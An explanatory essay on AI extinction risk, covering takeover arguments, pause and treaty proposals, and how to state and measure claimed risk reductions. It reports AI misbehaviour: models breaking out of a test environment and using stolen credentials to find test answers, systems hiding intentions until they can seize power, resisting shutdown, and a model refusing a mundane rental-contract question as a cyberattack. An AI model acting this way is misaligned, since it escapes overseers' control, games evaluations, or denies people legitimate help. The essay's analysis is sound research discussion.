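# What would count as a solution to AI extinction risk, and how to judge claims to have one

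## Extinction risk from AI and the kinds of solution proposed

The extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the probability that AI causes the death of every human being within a stated period. The idea reached a wide public in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement. It ranked "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war and called for a worldwide effort to reduce it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent scientists, among the signatories. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who run companies that build the technology, also signed. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers kept the statement short because people found it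 difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a brief text might open up the discussion. The statement did not explain how AI would kill everyone or what should be done to prevent it.

Most of the concern is about superintelligence, which means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. How dangerous such a system would be depends largely on its alignment, meaning whether it pursues what its developers or users intend and does not seek power against their wishes. Small failures of alignment are common. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a case from earlier work in which researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes in view, and the agent learned to put a bucket over its head. People worry about a larger failure called loss of control, in which AI systems gain power nobody meant them to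 have and humans cannot take it back.

### How advanced AI could kill everyone

*AI Survival Stories* (2025), by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, boils the argument down to two premises. AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The second premise leaves a lot unexplained. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the case into smaller claims that end with humanity powerless. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the problem for two decades, carries it through to everyone's death in MIRI's *The Problem* (2024). Joined together, the steps are roughly these:

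1. Companies learn to build AI systems that outdo the best humans at work that brings power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. The systems also make and carry out plans, using a realistic picture of the world.
2. Such systems are so useful that companies and governments have strong reasons to build and deploy them.
3. It is much harder to build one that never seeks unintended power than to build one that would, but that looks good enough to deploy.
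4. Some deployed systems do seek power in ways nobody intended, and do enormous damage. (Carlsmith suggests more than a trillion dollars' worth.)
5. People fail to stop them, and nearly all of humanity permanently loses power.
6. The systems then use the Earth in ways that humans do not survive.

An AI would not need to hate people to endanger them, the argument goes, because power helps with almost any goal. A chess program captures pieces because captures help it win. MIRI argues that, by the same logic, a highly capable system with the goal of moving a ball up a hill would treat a person in its path as an obstacle. It would treat an attempt to switch it off the same way, since it cannot move the ball once it is off. This is called instrumental convergence, because very different final goals converge on the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and staying in operation.

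Giving an AI system the right goals would avoid the problem, but developers do not write its goals directly. They train a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers, until its behaviour looks right, and they have only a limited ability to tell from the numbers what goals it has. MIRI compares the result with human appetite. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, and people ended up with a taste for sugar and fat, which helped them do so until junk food was invented. Testing is of limited help because a misaligned system would have good reason to behave well until it had a chance to seize power, so its behaviour before then may not show what it would do with that chance.

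Carlsmith thinks people might correct the problem in time. Serious incidents could bring recalls, new laws and even global bans, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back nuclear power. These responses take time, though, and there may be little of it if AI research comes to depend on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. MIRI is far more pessimistic. It pictures superintelligence, at a minimum, as a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock and think ten thousand times faster than ordinary people, getting through nearly two hundred years of thought each week. MIRI grants that their experiments would speed up far less, but expects the scientists to find ways to need fewer of them.

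The last step of the argument, from powerlessness to death, is less secure than the ones before it, so one can accept that people would lose control and still doubt that all of them would die. MIRI gives several reasons to expect extinction. A system might take the matter and energy that people live on, or get rid of people because they could build a rival to it. It might also expand its industry until the waste heat made the planet uninhabitable. But *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, forecasts that a large fraction of people would die and that literal extinction is unlikely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people live scattered across the globe in very different circumstances, so anyone who predicts extinction has to show why survival and adaptation would fail everywhere.

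Some researchers think the whole scenario is very unlikely. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see AI as a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity, and reject treating it like a separate species (summarised in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their theses, including the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

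Thorstad's objection is narrower and harder to answer. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, the fact that power would be useful to an AI system does not show that the system will pursue it, let alone to the point of disempowering humanity. He adds that language models have a good grasp of morality. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and explained why.

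However, a model's answer in a chat is weak evidence of how it will behave during a long task. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that in the summer of 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and used stolen credentials to get into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the test they were taking. So capable models will sometimes take access they were not given because it helps with a task, which is what the argument predicts, on a small scale. But Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, and cheating on a test is very far from disempowering humanity, so Thorstad's main point still holds.

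### Extinction, existential catastrophe and takeover

Extinction, existential catastrophe and takeover are different outcomes, though people often use the terms interchangeably, and a proposal that prevents one may do nothing to prevent another. Extinction means that no human is left alive. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. A takeover is a loss of control that leaves AI systems as the dominant power, and takeover risk is the probability of that happening. In some versions of takeover, some people would survive.

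AI could cause human extinction without taking over. For example, someone could use a perfectly obedient AI system to design a disease that kills everyone. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans, and in several of them a state, an institution or a single person intends the killing. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, regards this kind of risk as the fundamental danger because superintelligence would confer enormous power and make dangerous technologies easier to create, whether or not it went rogue. He thinks many people find only the rogue scenario implausible but dismiss the whole risk because of it.

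*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove as an example of an existential catastrophe in which people survive and no AI system rules. Human rulers might use AI to watch everyone and stop any opposition before it formed. Alternatively, AI systems might take over and leave people alive and fed, but with no say in what happened next.

| Case | Does everyone die? | Do AI systems rule? | Is it an existential catastrophe? |
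|---|---|---|---|
| Someone uses obedient AI to make a disease that kills everybody | Yes | No | Yes |
| Human dictators use AI to stay in power forever | No | No | Yes |
| AI systems take over and leave people alive but powerless | No | Yes | Almost certainly |
| AI systems take over and kill everybody | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The words "almost certainly" reflect Carlsmith's point that humanity's loss of power would be much less bad if the AI systems in charge went on to create a good future. He doubts they would, but the question involves values as well as facts, and a definition cannot settle it.

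### Technical, governance and political solutions

Proposals to lower these risks differ in what they try to change. A technical solution is a method that makes AI systems safer. A governance solution is a rule, institution or agreement that constrains who builds or uses AI, and how. A political solution is a change in will, incentives or power that leads people to adopt and keep to a rule or method.

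One aim is to ensure that nobody builds an unsafe system. A technical solution would need a training method that produces a safe system where current methods might produce a dangerous one, and tests that expose a dangerous system while it is still too weak to do much harm. If both worked, developers could go ahead and build. MIRI thinks neither will be ready soon, and its leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments step in.

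MIRI wants governments to create what it calls an "off switch" for the most advanced AI development. Officials would identify the developers, track the specialised hardware, and confine advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites. They would also decide in advance who can order a shutdown and how to carry it out. This governance solution could work even if nobody knew how to make a superintelligence safe, because it can stop people from building one, but it would not provide a way to build a safe one later.

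Somebody still has to agree to the off switch and use it, and competition makes that hard. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a game where each gains by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would do better if they cooperated. All the AI companies might be safer if all of them slowed down, but a company that slows down alone loses ground. Governments reason in the same way. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said in September 2026 that "we can't pause" because China would not pause either. A political solution has to change these incentives. Some of the experts in Nolan's report favour a deal like those on nuclear arms, in which each side limits itself and can check that the other has done the same.

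Many real measures combine more than one kind of solution. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic take two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. Scribner (2026), in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, notes that Mythos came back in a limited form once it had extra safeguards, so a governance order was combined with technical safeguards. A device that reports where AI chips are and what they are doing is part of a governance solution, even though it takes engineering to build, because it lets inspectors enforce a rule but does not make any AI system safer.

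The most prominent proposal of 2026 spans all three kinds. In July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement with 1,386 signatures according to its website. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without necessarily stopping it. The signatories warned that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. As Nolan stresses, they did not ask any company to slow down yet, but wanted the option to do so. They asked mostly for governance and the tools to support it, but any time gained by pacing would go partly to technical safety work. Publishing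 the statement was also a political act, since executives of competing companies jointly told Washington that none of them could slow down alone. Meta AI's Shengjia Zhao warned when he signed that the plan works only if it is international, and that "a bad implementation can make things worse."

By autumn 2026, people inside the AI laboratories were speaking unusually frankly about the danger. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said that his company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Scribner reports that both companies had halted some development over safety concerns and resumed it after adding safeguards. Opinion outside the laboratories was divided. *AI researchers sound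 alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems. Members of the US Congress were considering bills as strict as a permanent ban on superintelligence, and the European Union wanted global rules. President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction, according to *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026).

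## Why a finished solution is hard to write down

In November 2024, TIME published *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* by Otto Barten of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory. Barten thought people had stayed passive partly because no solution seemed to exist. He proposed a treaty whose members, including at least the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to loss of control. He did not consider alignment a solution because he thought alignment research was moving much more slowly than AI itself, people disagreed deeply about which values to give a superintelligence, and one friendly system would not necessarily stop an unfriendly one.

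Barten left it to the AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models in Britain, the United States, China and elsewhere, to decide how close was too close. When he shared the article on an online forum, a commenter called it clickbait to announce a solution and then leave the crucial details for the institutes to work out later. Barten replied that the headline was TIME's, and he changed the title on the forum. He still believed there was a solution, but he had only meant to outline it, and others would have to fill in a lot, including when to pause.

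The commenter had a point. Almost anyone can agree to stop when AI gets too dangerous, because the promise commits them to nothing until somebody defines "too dangerous". Barten's defence is reasonable up to a point, since a treaty can leave technical limits to experts. But here the experts would have to measure something nobody yet knows how to measure.

### Testing against an outcome nobody can observe

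The systems people worry about most do not exist yet, so all the evidence about remedies comes from weaker systems. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models were "pretty well aligned" but that he was still very worried about future ones. Those views are compatible if alignment gets harder as systems improve.

Geoffrey Irving is chief scientist of Resolution, a nonprofit that studies how to align superintelligence. He previously held the same post at the UK AI Security Institute, after working on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In a 2026 interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he said he expects a "phase shift" when models pass human level. Until then, people can judge most of a model's work. After that, developers will need AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, and none of today's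 data come from that situation.

Irving illustrated the problem with Sparrow, a model that he and his colleagues trained at DeepMind in about 2022. It answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. After the team also trained it on poetry, it still answered questions without racism but would readily write horribly racist poems. The interviewer, Tom Reed, suggested that a more capable model would never make that mistake. Irving accepted that better models may generalise better, but said Anthropic's Fable had just refused a mundane question about his rental contract as though it were a cyberattack. These anecdotes show that good behaviour on one kind of task can fail to carry over to another, but not that a superintelligence would go wrong.

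Researchers can try to study future AI indirectly by working on the best models available, designing small experiments that reproduce a problem they expect later, or describing a superintelligence mathematically and working out whether a safety method would succeed. All three approaches depend on guessing correctly what superintelligence will be like. For example, some researchers hope to supervise AI systems by making them debate each other. Irving says current models can't sustain an argument beyond a couple of turns, while people can keep going for hours, so experiments on today's models miss much of what a long debate between superintelligences would involve.

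Extinction also can't be used as a test outcome. A drug trial can count deaths, but nobody would be left to record a human extinction. People will always find that humanity has survived so far, even if it survived by luck.

Even without that problem, the record would be far too short. Barten suggested that developers could go on building general AI if they showed a regulator that the risk of loss of control was below, say, 0.002% a year (one in 50,000), which he described as the accepted threshold for nuclear reactors. If the yearly risk is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* years safely is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which drops to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. Humanity would therefore need about 150,000 years without a loss of control to show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below Barten's limit.

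A regulator would therefore have to reason from smaller, observable events, such as how often a model takes access it was not given. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step toward catastrophe does not automatically support the whole path. Likewise, blocking one step makes that path less likely, but nobody can say how much the overall risk has fallen without checking for other paths.

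Engineers often learn from failure and try again, and so far AI companies have been able to do the same. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien's review of the year, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), reports that the Hugging Face break-in was part of a longer run of trouble at OpenAI, in which successive groups of AI agents started up and were wiped out over the summer. People could wipe them out because the agents were not capable enough to prevent it. People could not do this after a real loss of control, so there might be no second attempt.

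Companies still learn a great deal about security and detection from small failures, but these failures don't show what a model would do with a real chance to seize power. Irving sees no strong argument that a model which cheats in small ways would turn good once it realised it could do something much bigger.

### Remedies that change people's behaviour

AI systems that developers train to win under a set of rules may adapt to those rules, as people do, whereas a bridge does not get better at hiding cracks when engineers inspect it more often. Irving described experiments by Beth Barnes, whom he hired at OpenAI, that tested debate with people in place of AI systems. Two debaters argued over the answer to a physics problem in front of a judge who did not know it, and one of them was lying. Barnes kept finding flaws in the rules and fixing them until she found one she could not fix. The liar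 would give an argument so complicated that neither debater could find the mistake in it, and then say that an honest opponent should be able to point to the mistake. Irving says there is still no good solution to this problem.

Companies and governments adapt too. Barten expected this to help his treaty, because once the most powerful countries had joined, each would want to check on the others and stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. The writer Scott Alexander worries about the opposite response. In *Against SURA* (2026), he attacks the idea that a company should "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" (SURA) whatever its rivals do. Alexander would like a global pause that lasted decades, but if the race continues, he wants the companies that take alignment seriously to be in front, so that they can spend their lead on alignment research just before superintelligence arrives. He thinks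 a careful company that stops too early gives up that lead and leaves the race to less careful ones. The effect of stopping therefore depends on what everyone else does next, and describing the remedy isn't enough to settle that.

### No agreed point at which the work is done

Even if everyone agreed on how to measure the danger, they would still have to decide how much of it to accept. Barten's figure applies to each model, so fifty models that each just met it could together pose a risk of about 0.1% a year. He also borrowed the figure from reactors, but a reactor accident leaves nearly everyone in the world alive to deal with it.

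Other proposals have different end points. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Some campaigners would wait as long as it takes to get broad scientific agreement that superintelligence is safe and strong public support for it. These end points can easily conflict, because the delay could run out in 2040 while scientists still had no idea how to align a superintelligence.

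There is also no scale on which to mark a safe point. Sienicki and Sienicki compare what AI systems can do with people's capacity to understand and control them, and point out that neither has an agreed unit. People might still have plenty of control as the gap between the two widens, or too little even if it stays the same.

### Wicked and super wicked problems

Many of these difficulties are familiar from ordinary social policy. Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, described them in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They argued that science deals with "tame" problems, such as a mathematical equation, where people can state the question clearly and recognise the answer, while social policy deals with "wicked" ones. Nobody can describe a wicked problem definitively, and in a society with many different values, people disagree about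 what the public good is. There is also no point at which a wicked problem is clearly solved, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience.

Rittel and Webber listed ten properties of wicked problems. They never meant the list as a strict test, but most of the properties fit AI extinction risk at least partly.

| Property of a wicked problem | Does AI extinction risk have it? |
|---|---|
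| There is no definitive statement of the problem | Partly. "Every human dies" is clear, but people disagree about what would cause it |
| There is no stopping rule | Yes |
| Solutions are good or bad, not true or false | Partly. Survival is a matter of fact, but how much to give up for it is not |
| There is no immediate test of a solution | Yes |
| Every attempt counts, because there is no room for trial and error | Only where people cannot reverse a failure |
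| Nobody can list all the possible solutions | Yes |
| Every problem is essentially unique | Mostly, though nuclear arms control offers some lessons |
| It may be a symptom of another problem | Partly. Competition makes it worse, but a single developer could still lose control |
| The explanation people choose determines the remedy | Yes. Blaming bad training leads to research, and blaming the race leads to a treaty |
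| The planner has no right to be wrong | Yes |

The first row matters because much of what makes ordinary policy problems wicked is disagreement about the goal, and here the goal is unusually clear. People who want to end poverty have to argue about what counts as poverty and what a fair society would look like. Hardly anyone wants humanity to die out, so the arguments are about how likely extinction is and how much it is worth giving up to avoid it.

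Kelly Levin and three colleagues later described an even harder class, which they called "super wicked". Levin, Cashore and colleagues (2012), in *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems*, had climate change in mind. Gruetzemacher (2018), in *Rethinking AI Strategy and Policy as Entangled Super Wicked Problems*, applied their four features to the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can think roughly as broadly as a person:

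- **Time is running out.** Gruetzemacher cited a survey in which most experts expected such AI within a hundred years. By 2026, Irving thought that what people did in the next two to ten years would decide whether humanity survived.
- **The people trying to end the problem are also causing it.** This fits very well. The heads of leading AI companies have signed warnings about the technology their own companies build.
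- **No central authority is in charge.** This is only half true. No world body controls AI development, but the US government did make Anthropic take two models offline in June 2026. Irving also thinks you could list fewer than ten people in the world whose agreement would be enough to slow things down, which nobody could say about carbon emissions.
- **People put short-term benefits first, even when they know the long-term harm.** Gruetzemacher thought it unlikely that people would delay big improvements in their quality of life. Many AI researchers now say they want to slow down, which counts a little against him, although wanting a delay is much easier than putting up with one.

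Gruetzemacher also contrasted AI with climate change, where he thought everyone gained from cooperating. That seems too simple. A country can benefit from other countries' emissions cuts without making its own, and everyone gains from avoiding extinction. His contrast is more plausible for companies or countries that think they can win the AI race safely, because they may well prefer winning to cooperating.

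Barten mentioned this paper in his TIME article and attributed much of the apparent difficulty to alignment. But the four features are mainly about politics. They would hinder a treaty at least as much as a research programme, so pursuing a treaty instead of alignment does not avoid them.

The paper also offers a more modest idea of success, taken from the systems theorist Russell Ackoff. People *solve* a problem when they find the best possible outcome, *resolve* it when they find one that is good enough, and *dissolve* it when they change the situation so that the choice no longer matters. A lasting ban on superintelligence would dissolve the question of how to align one, and Barten's treaty would do so for as long as the halt lasted. Rules that kept the risk acceptably low would resolve the problem.

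### The comparison with aviation and nuclear power

Aviation and nuclear power look like encouraging precedents if a "good enough" solution is acceptable. Neither has completely solved its safety problems. Planes still crash, but accident records show that flying has become far safer. If a finished solution had been required first, no plane would have been allowed to fly. So the lack of a complete solution to AI risk is a poor reason to reject a measure that would reduce it.

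AI lacks aviation's route to safety, in which investigators study each crash and airlines fix the rest of the fleet. Nuclear engineers cannot wait for hundreds of meltdowns, but they can estimate how likely one is from records of pumps and valves, which fail often enough to count. Nobody has comparable records for the parts of a superintelligence. Separate accidents also give engineers time to learn, but Sienicki and Sienicki point out that AI failures could be correlated if important institutions rely on the same models, so one flaw might appear in many places at once.

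Barten quotes a different comparison with flight from Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, who said the debate about existential risk was like "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920." Nobody in 1920 could have written useful safety rules for jet airliners, but the world could wait to write them because early jet crashes killed only the people on board and some on the ground, and everyone else could learn from them. The analogy works well for AI failures of that size. Companies can count how often their models break out of a test environment and reduce that number.

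### Acting before anyone settles the disputes

Irving thinks waiting for the answers is a mistake. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (2026), an essay for TIME, he put the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at about 50% and stressed that the number reflects how many basic questions remain open. He does not expect people to answer them until it is too late to change course.

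Irving's own disagreements have lasted. He told 80,000 Hours that he and Anthropic's Dario Amodei were having the same dispute in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought that a model trained on good behaviour would generalise to good behaviour if it was made bigger. Irving doubted that then and still does. He also disagrees with people who are more pessimistic than he is. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026) of a debate in August, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, said that aligning superintelligence was beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement. In a 2024 TIME profile, he had called alignment a solvable problem on which researchers were making slow progress.

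Yet Irving wants to pause now, MIRI wants governments to be able to shut down advanced development, and Amodei signed the statement asking for the tools to slow it. They reached these positions without having to agree on how hard alignment is, which supports Irving's advice not to let "thorny disputes" take over urgent discussions. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of the essay, reports that he wants to act quickly partly because he thinks AI could kill everyone by hacking, persuading people, hiding its thoughts and coordinating between agents, and companies already train for very similar skills.

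Uncertainty alone does not justify a pause, since someone equally unsure could prefer to carry on. The case for a pause depends on how much harm each mistake would do. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace argues that stopping too much would do tiny harm compared with stopping too little. She also thinks a halt is unlikely to last for an extremely long time, because people would not forget about something so useful. Her second claim is weaker, since Italy closed its nuclear plants after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 and went decades without nuclear power of its own. Still, people can reverse even a halt of several decades, unlike extinction.

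It also matters who pauses. Irving told 80,000 Hours that it would be hard for one company to slow down alone, but in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), his reply to Alexander, he defends a limited unilateral pause. A leading company would stop training its most advanced models, define the pause to suit its own teams, and move staff to alignment and product work. If its rivals did not follow, it would resume training. This addresses much of Alexander's worry about giving up a lead for nothing. But the company would still have to judge whether its rivals were following, probably from ambiguous evidence, and Irving says companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence.

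## Stating the claim: which outcome, compared with what, by when

Supporters of pauses, treaties and new training methods all say that their proposal "reduces extinction risk". On its own, that claim is almost impossible to disprove. If humanity is still alive in ten years, they can take some of the credit, and if the danger has grown, they can say it would have grown faster without their proposal.

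A claim that could turn out to be wrong needs an outcome, a baseline, a period and an amount. The baseline is what would happen without the proposal. An invented example is: "If the United States and China sign this treaty in 2027, the probability that AI kills everyone before 2050 will be 15%. If they don't sign, and carry on as they are now, it will be 20%." Nobody can check either percentage directly, but a critic can dispute them. She might argue that one side would hide a data centre, so the treaty would change very little, or that the companies were going to slow down anyway, so the risk without a treaty was never as high as 20%.

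The baseline is easy to get wrong. People who oppose building superintelligence sometimes compare it with a safe world in which nobody builds it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom objects that a world without superintelligence would not be safe, since about 170,000 people die every day and other technologies also threaten humanity. It is also easy to forget that other people will react to the proposal. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slowing American AI companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and weaker algorithms to steal. If they are right, anyone who assumes that China would continue at its present speed will underestimate the effect of an American slowdown.

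### Absolute and relative reductions

A fall in risk from 20% to 15% is an absolute reduction of five percentage points and a relative reduction of a quarter. Either description is fine among people who agree on the starting point, but estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. MIRI's leaders put it above 90% if governments don't act. Irving says about 50%, and other people think 1% is too high.

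Suppose two people agree that a treaty would cut extinction risk by a quarter, but one puts the risk without it at 90% and the other at 1%. For the first person, the treaty would remove 22.5 percentage points of risk, which probably makes it the most important thing any government could do. For the second, it would remove a quarter of a point. If the treaty's supporters had instead promised a cut of five points, the second person would have had to reject the claim, because they think there is only one point to remove. A relative figure makes it easier for people with different starting estimates to discuss the same proposal, but it doesn't show how much risk the proposal would remove, so a good claim gives the risk before and after.

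### How small risks add up

The period matters because a risk that sounds small over a month may be very large over a decade. The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe in one period, given that it has not happened before. If *h*<sub>t</sub> is the hazard rate in period *t*, the cumulative risk over *T* periods is:

*R*(*T*) = 1 − (1 − *h*<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − *h*<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 − *h*<sub>T</sub>)

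Each bracket is the chance of surviving one period. Multiplying them gives the chance of surviving all the periods, and subtracting the result from one gives the risk.

Lifland and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project suggest that governments might eventually set a legal limit on risk and have independent assessors enforce it. Their example is that "companies must incur less than 1% existential risk per month". If the risk stayed at that limit, the chance of an existential catastrophe would be about 11% over one year (1 − 0.99<sup>12</sup>) and about 70% over ten years (1 − 0.99<sup>120</sup>).

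Lifland and colleagues were illustrating the form of a rule rather than recommending that number, and a government could tighten the limit as assessors improved. They also don't specify whether the 1% applies to each company or to all of them together. If five companies each ran an independent risk of 1% a month, the combined risk would be about 5% a month and 45% a year. To keep the risk over ten years to 1%, the combined limit would have to be about 0.008% a month, or one in 12,000.

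One strength of a monthly limit is that a company cannot meet it just by waiting. If a superintelligence had a 30% chance of killing everyone on the day of its launch, the rule would forbid the launch every month until somebody had brought that risk below 1%.

### Postponing a catastrophe and preventing one

Some risks build up for as long as a situation lasts, as the risk of nuclear war does while rival countries keep their weapons. The risk from launching a superintelligence might instead come mostly at once, as it does in a dangerous operation. If so, a delay can look like a success or a waste of time, depending on the date at which people measure the risk.

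Take an invented case in which a company plans to launch a superintelligence in 2030, with a 30% chance that it immediately kills everyone. A new law delays any launch by two years. Ignoring every other danger, these are some of the ways it could go:

| What happens | Risk by the end of 2031 | Risk by the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| There is no law, and the company launches in 2030 | 30% | 30% |
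| The company launches in 2032, having learned nothing | 0% | 30% |
| The company launches in 2032, after research has cut the risk by a tenth each year | 0% | 24.3% |
| A less careful company gets there first and launches in 2032 | 0% | 40% |

Suppose a politician promised that the law would remove the risk until the end of 2031. That promise would be kept in every case where the law passed, including the one where the law made extinction more likely. The 2040 column shows whether the law prevented anything.

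Postponing a catastrophe by two years would give eight billion people two more years of life, an enormous benefit even if the eventual risk is the same. But delay is a different benefit from a better chance of survival, and a supporter who can show only that a catastrophe would come later should not claim to have made it less likely.

A delay can prevent harm only if people use the time. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, starts from the point that safety work takes time, and that humanity will be destroyed if developers don't have enough of it at each stage to make the next stage safe. He expects AI systems to do much of the alignment research, but how long they get would still matter. He also lists ways that slowing down could backfire, such as progress building up behind the restrictions and then reaching a society that had not adapted to it.

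Slowing down for a year or two may not be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a response to the latest plan from Anthropic's chief executive, the AI Futures Project argues that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the group thinks the plan would probably need an international agreement.

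Waiting also carries risk, because something else could kill everyone in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* gives an example in which the risk of deploying a superintelligence falls by a tenth each year, while all other causes carry a 0.1% extinction risk each year. Waiting another year then reduces the total risk as long as the deployment risk is above about 1%. Starting from 30%, it would take about 32 years to fall to that level. But if research made only a hundredth as much progress each year, the safest choice would be to launch immediately, even at 30%, because waiting would add more risk than it removed. The decision depends heavily on the speed of safety research, which nobody can measure well.

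### Lasting reductions and the "time of perils"

Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* recounts that when Bostrom introduced the term in 2002, he included the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. Much of the concern is therefore about a very long future, which depends on humanity surviving this decade and all the later ones. Any constant risk of extinction per century, however small, makes extinction nearly certain eventually. For an even chance of lasting another million years, humanity would have to keep that risk to about 0.007% per century.

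The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term *existential security* for a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. If that is the goal, lowering the risk for a few years is valuable mainly because it gives people a better chance of reaching that state.

Many philosophers believe that existential risk is very high this century and that reducing it has astronomical value because the future could be so long. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that the higher the risk, the harder it is to defend the astronomical value. He thinks many of these philosophers have not acknowledged how much their arguments depend on humanity reaching that long future.

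In his simplest model, every century has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*, so the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. The future is worth four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 if it is 0.1%.

Suppose somebody halves this century's risk and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. If the risk is 20% per century, surviving this century is worth five centuries, counting this one. Halving the risk raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points, and a tenth of five centuries is half a century. If the risk is 2%, surviving this century is worth fifty centuries, but halving the risk adds only one percentage point, and a hundredth of fifty centuries is also half a century. In general, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *fv*, whatever the initial risk.

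An absolute reduction in risk is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing one percentage point is worth half a century when the risk is 2% but only a twentieth of a century when it is 20%. In a world that dangerous, people who survive this century will probably not last much longer. Even under one of Thorstad's more generous assumptions, that somebody could cut the risk by a tenth in every future century, the gain at 20% would be five-ninths of a century.

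The best way out, he thinks, is what people call the time of perils hypothesis. Existential risk is high now, but it will soon fall to a very low level if humanity survives. Thorstad works out what it would be worth to cut this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, if that were true. His answers, measured in centuries like this one, depend on how long the danger lasts and how low the risk goes afterwards:

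| Risk per century after the danger has passed | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

He compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger ends after the weekend, it makes sense to spend a great deal on surviving until Monday. If it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time they have.

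Thorstad sees little reason to expect such a fall in risk. Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but Thorstad complains that they hardly explain how. He doubts that greater unity between countries would be enough. If a government that answers to 5% of the world's people came to answer to everyone, it would have twenty times as many people to protect, but he thinks the argument needs a far bigger change.

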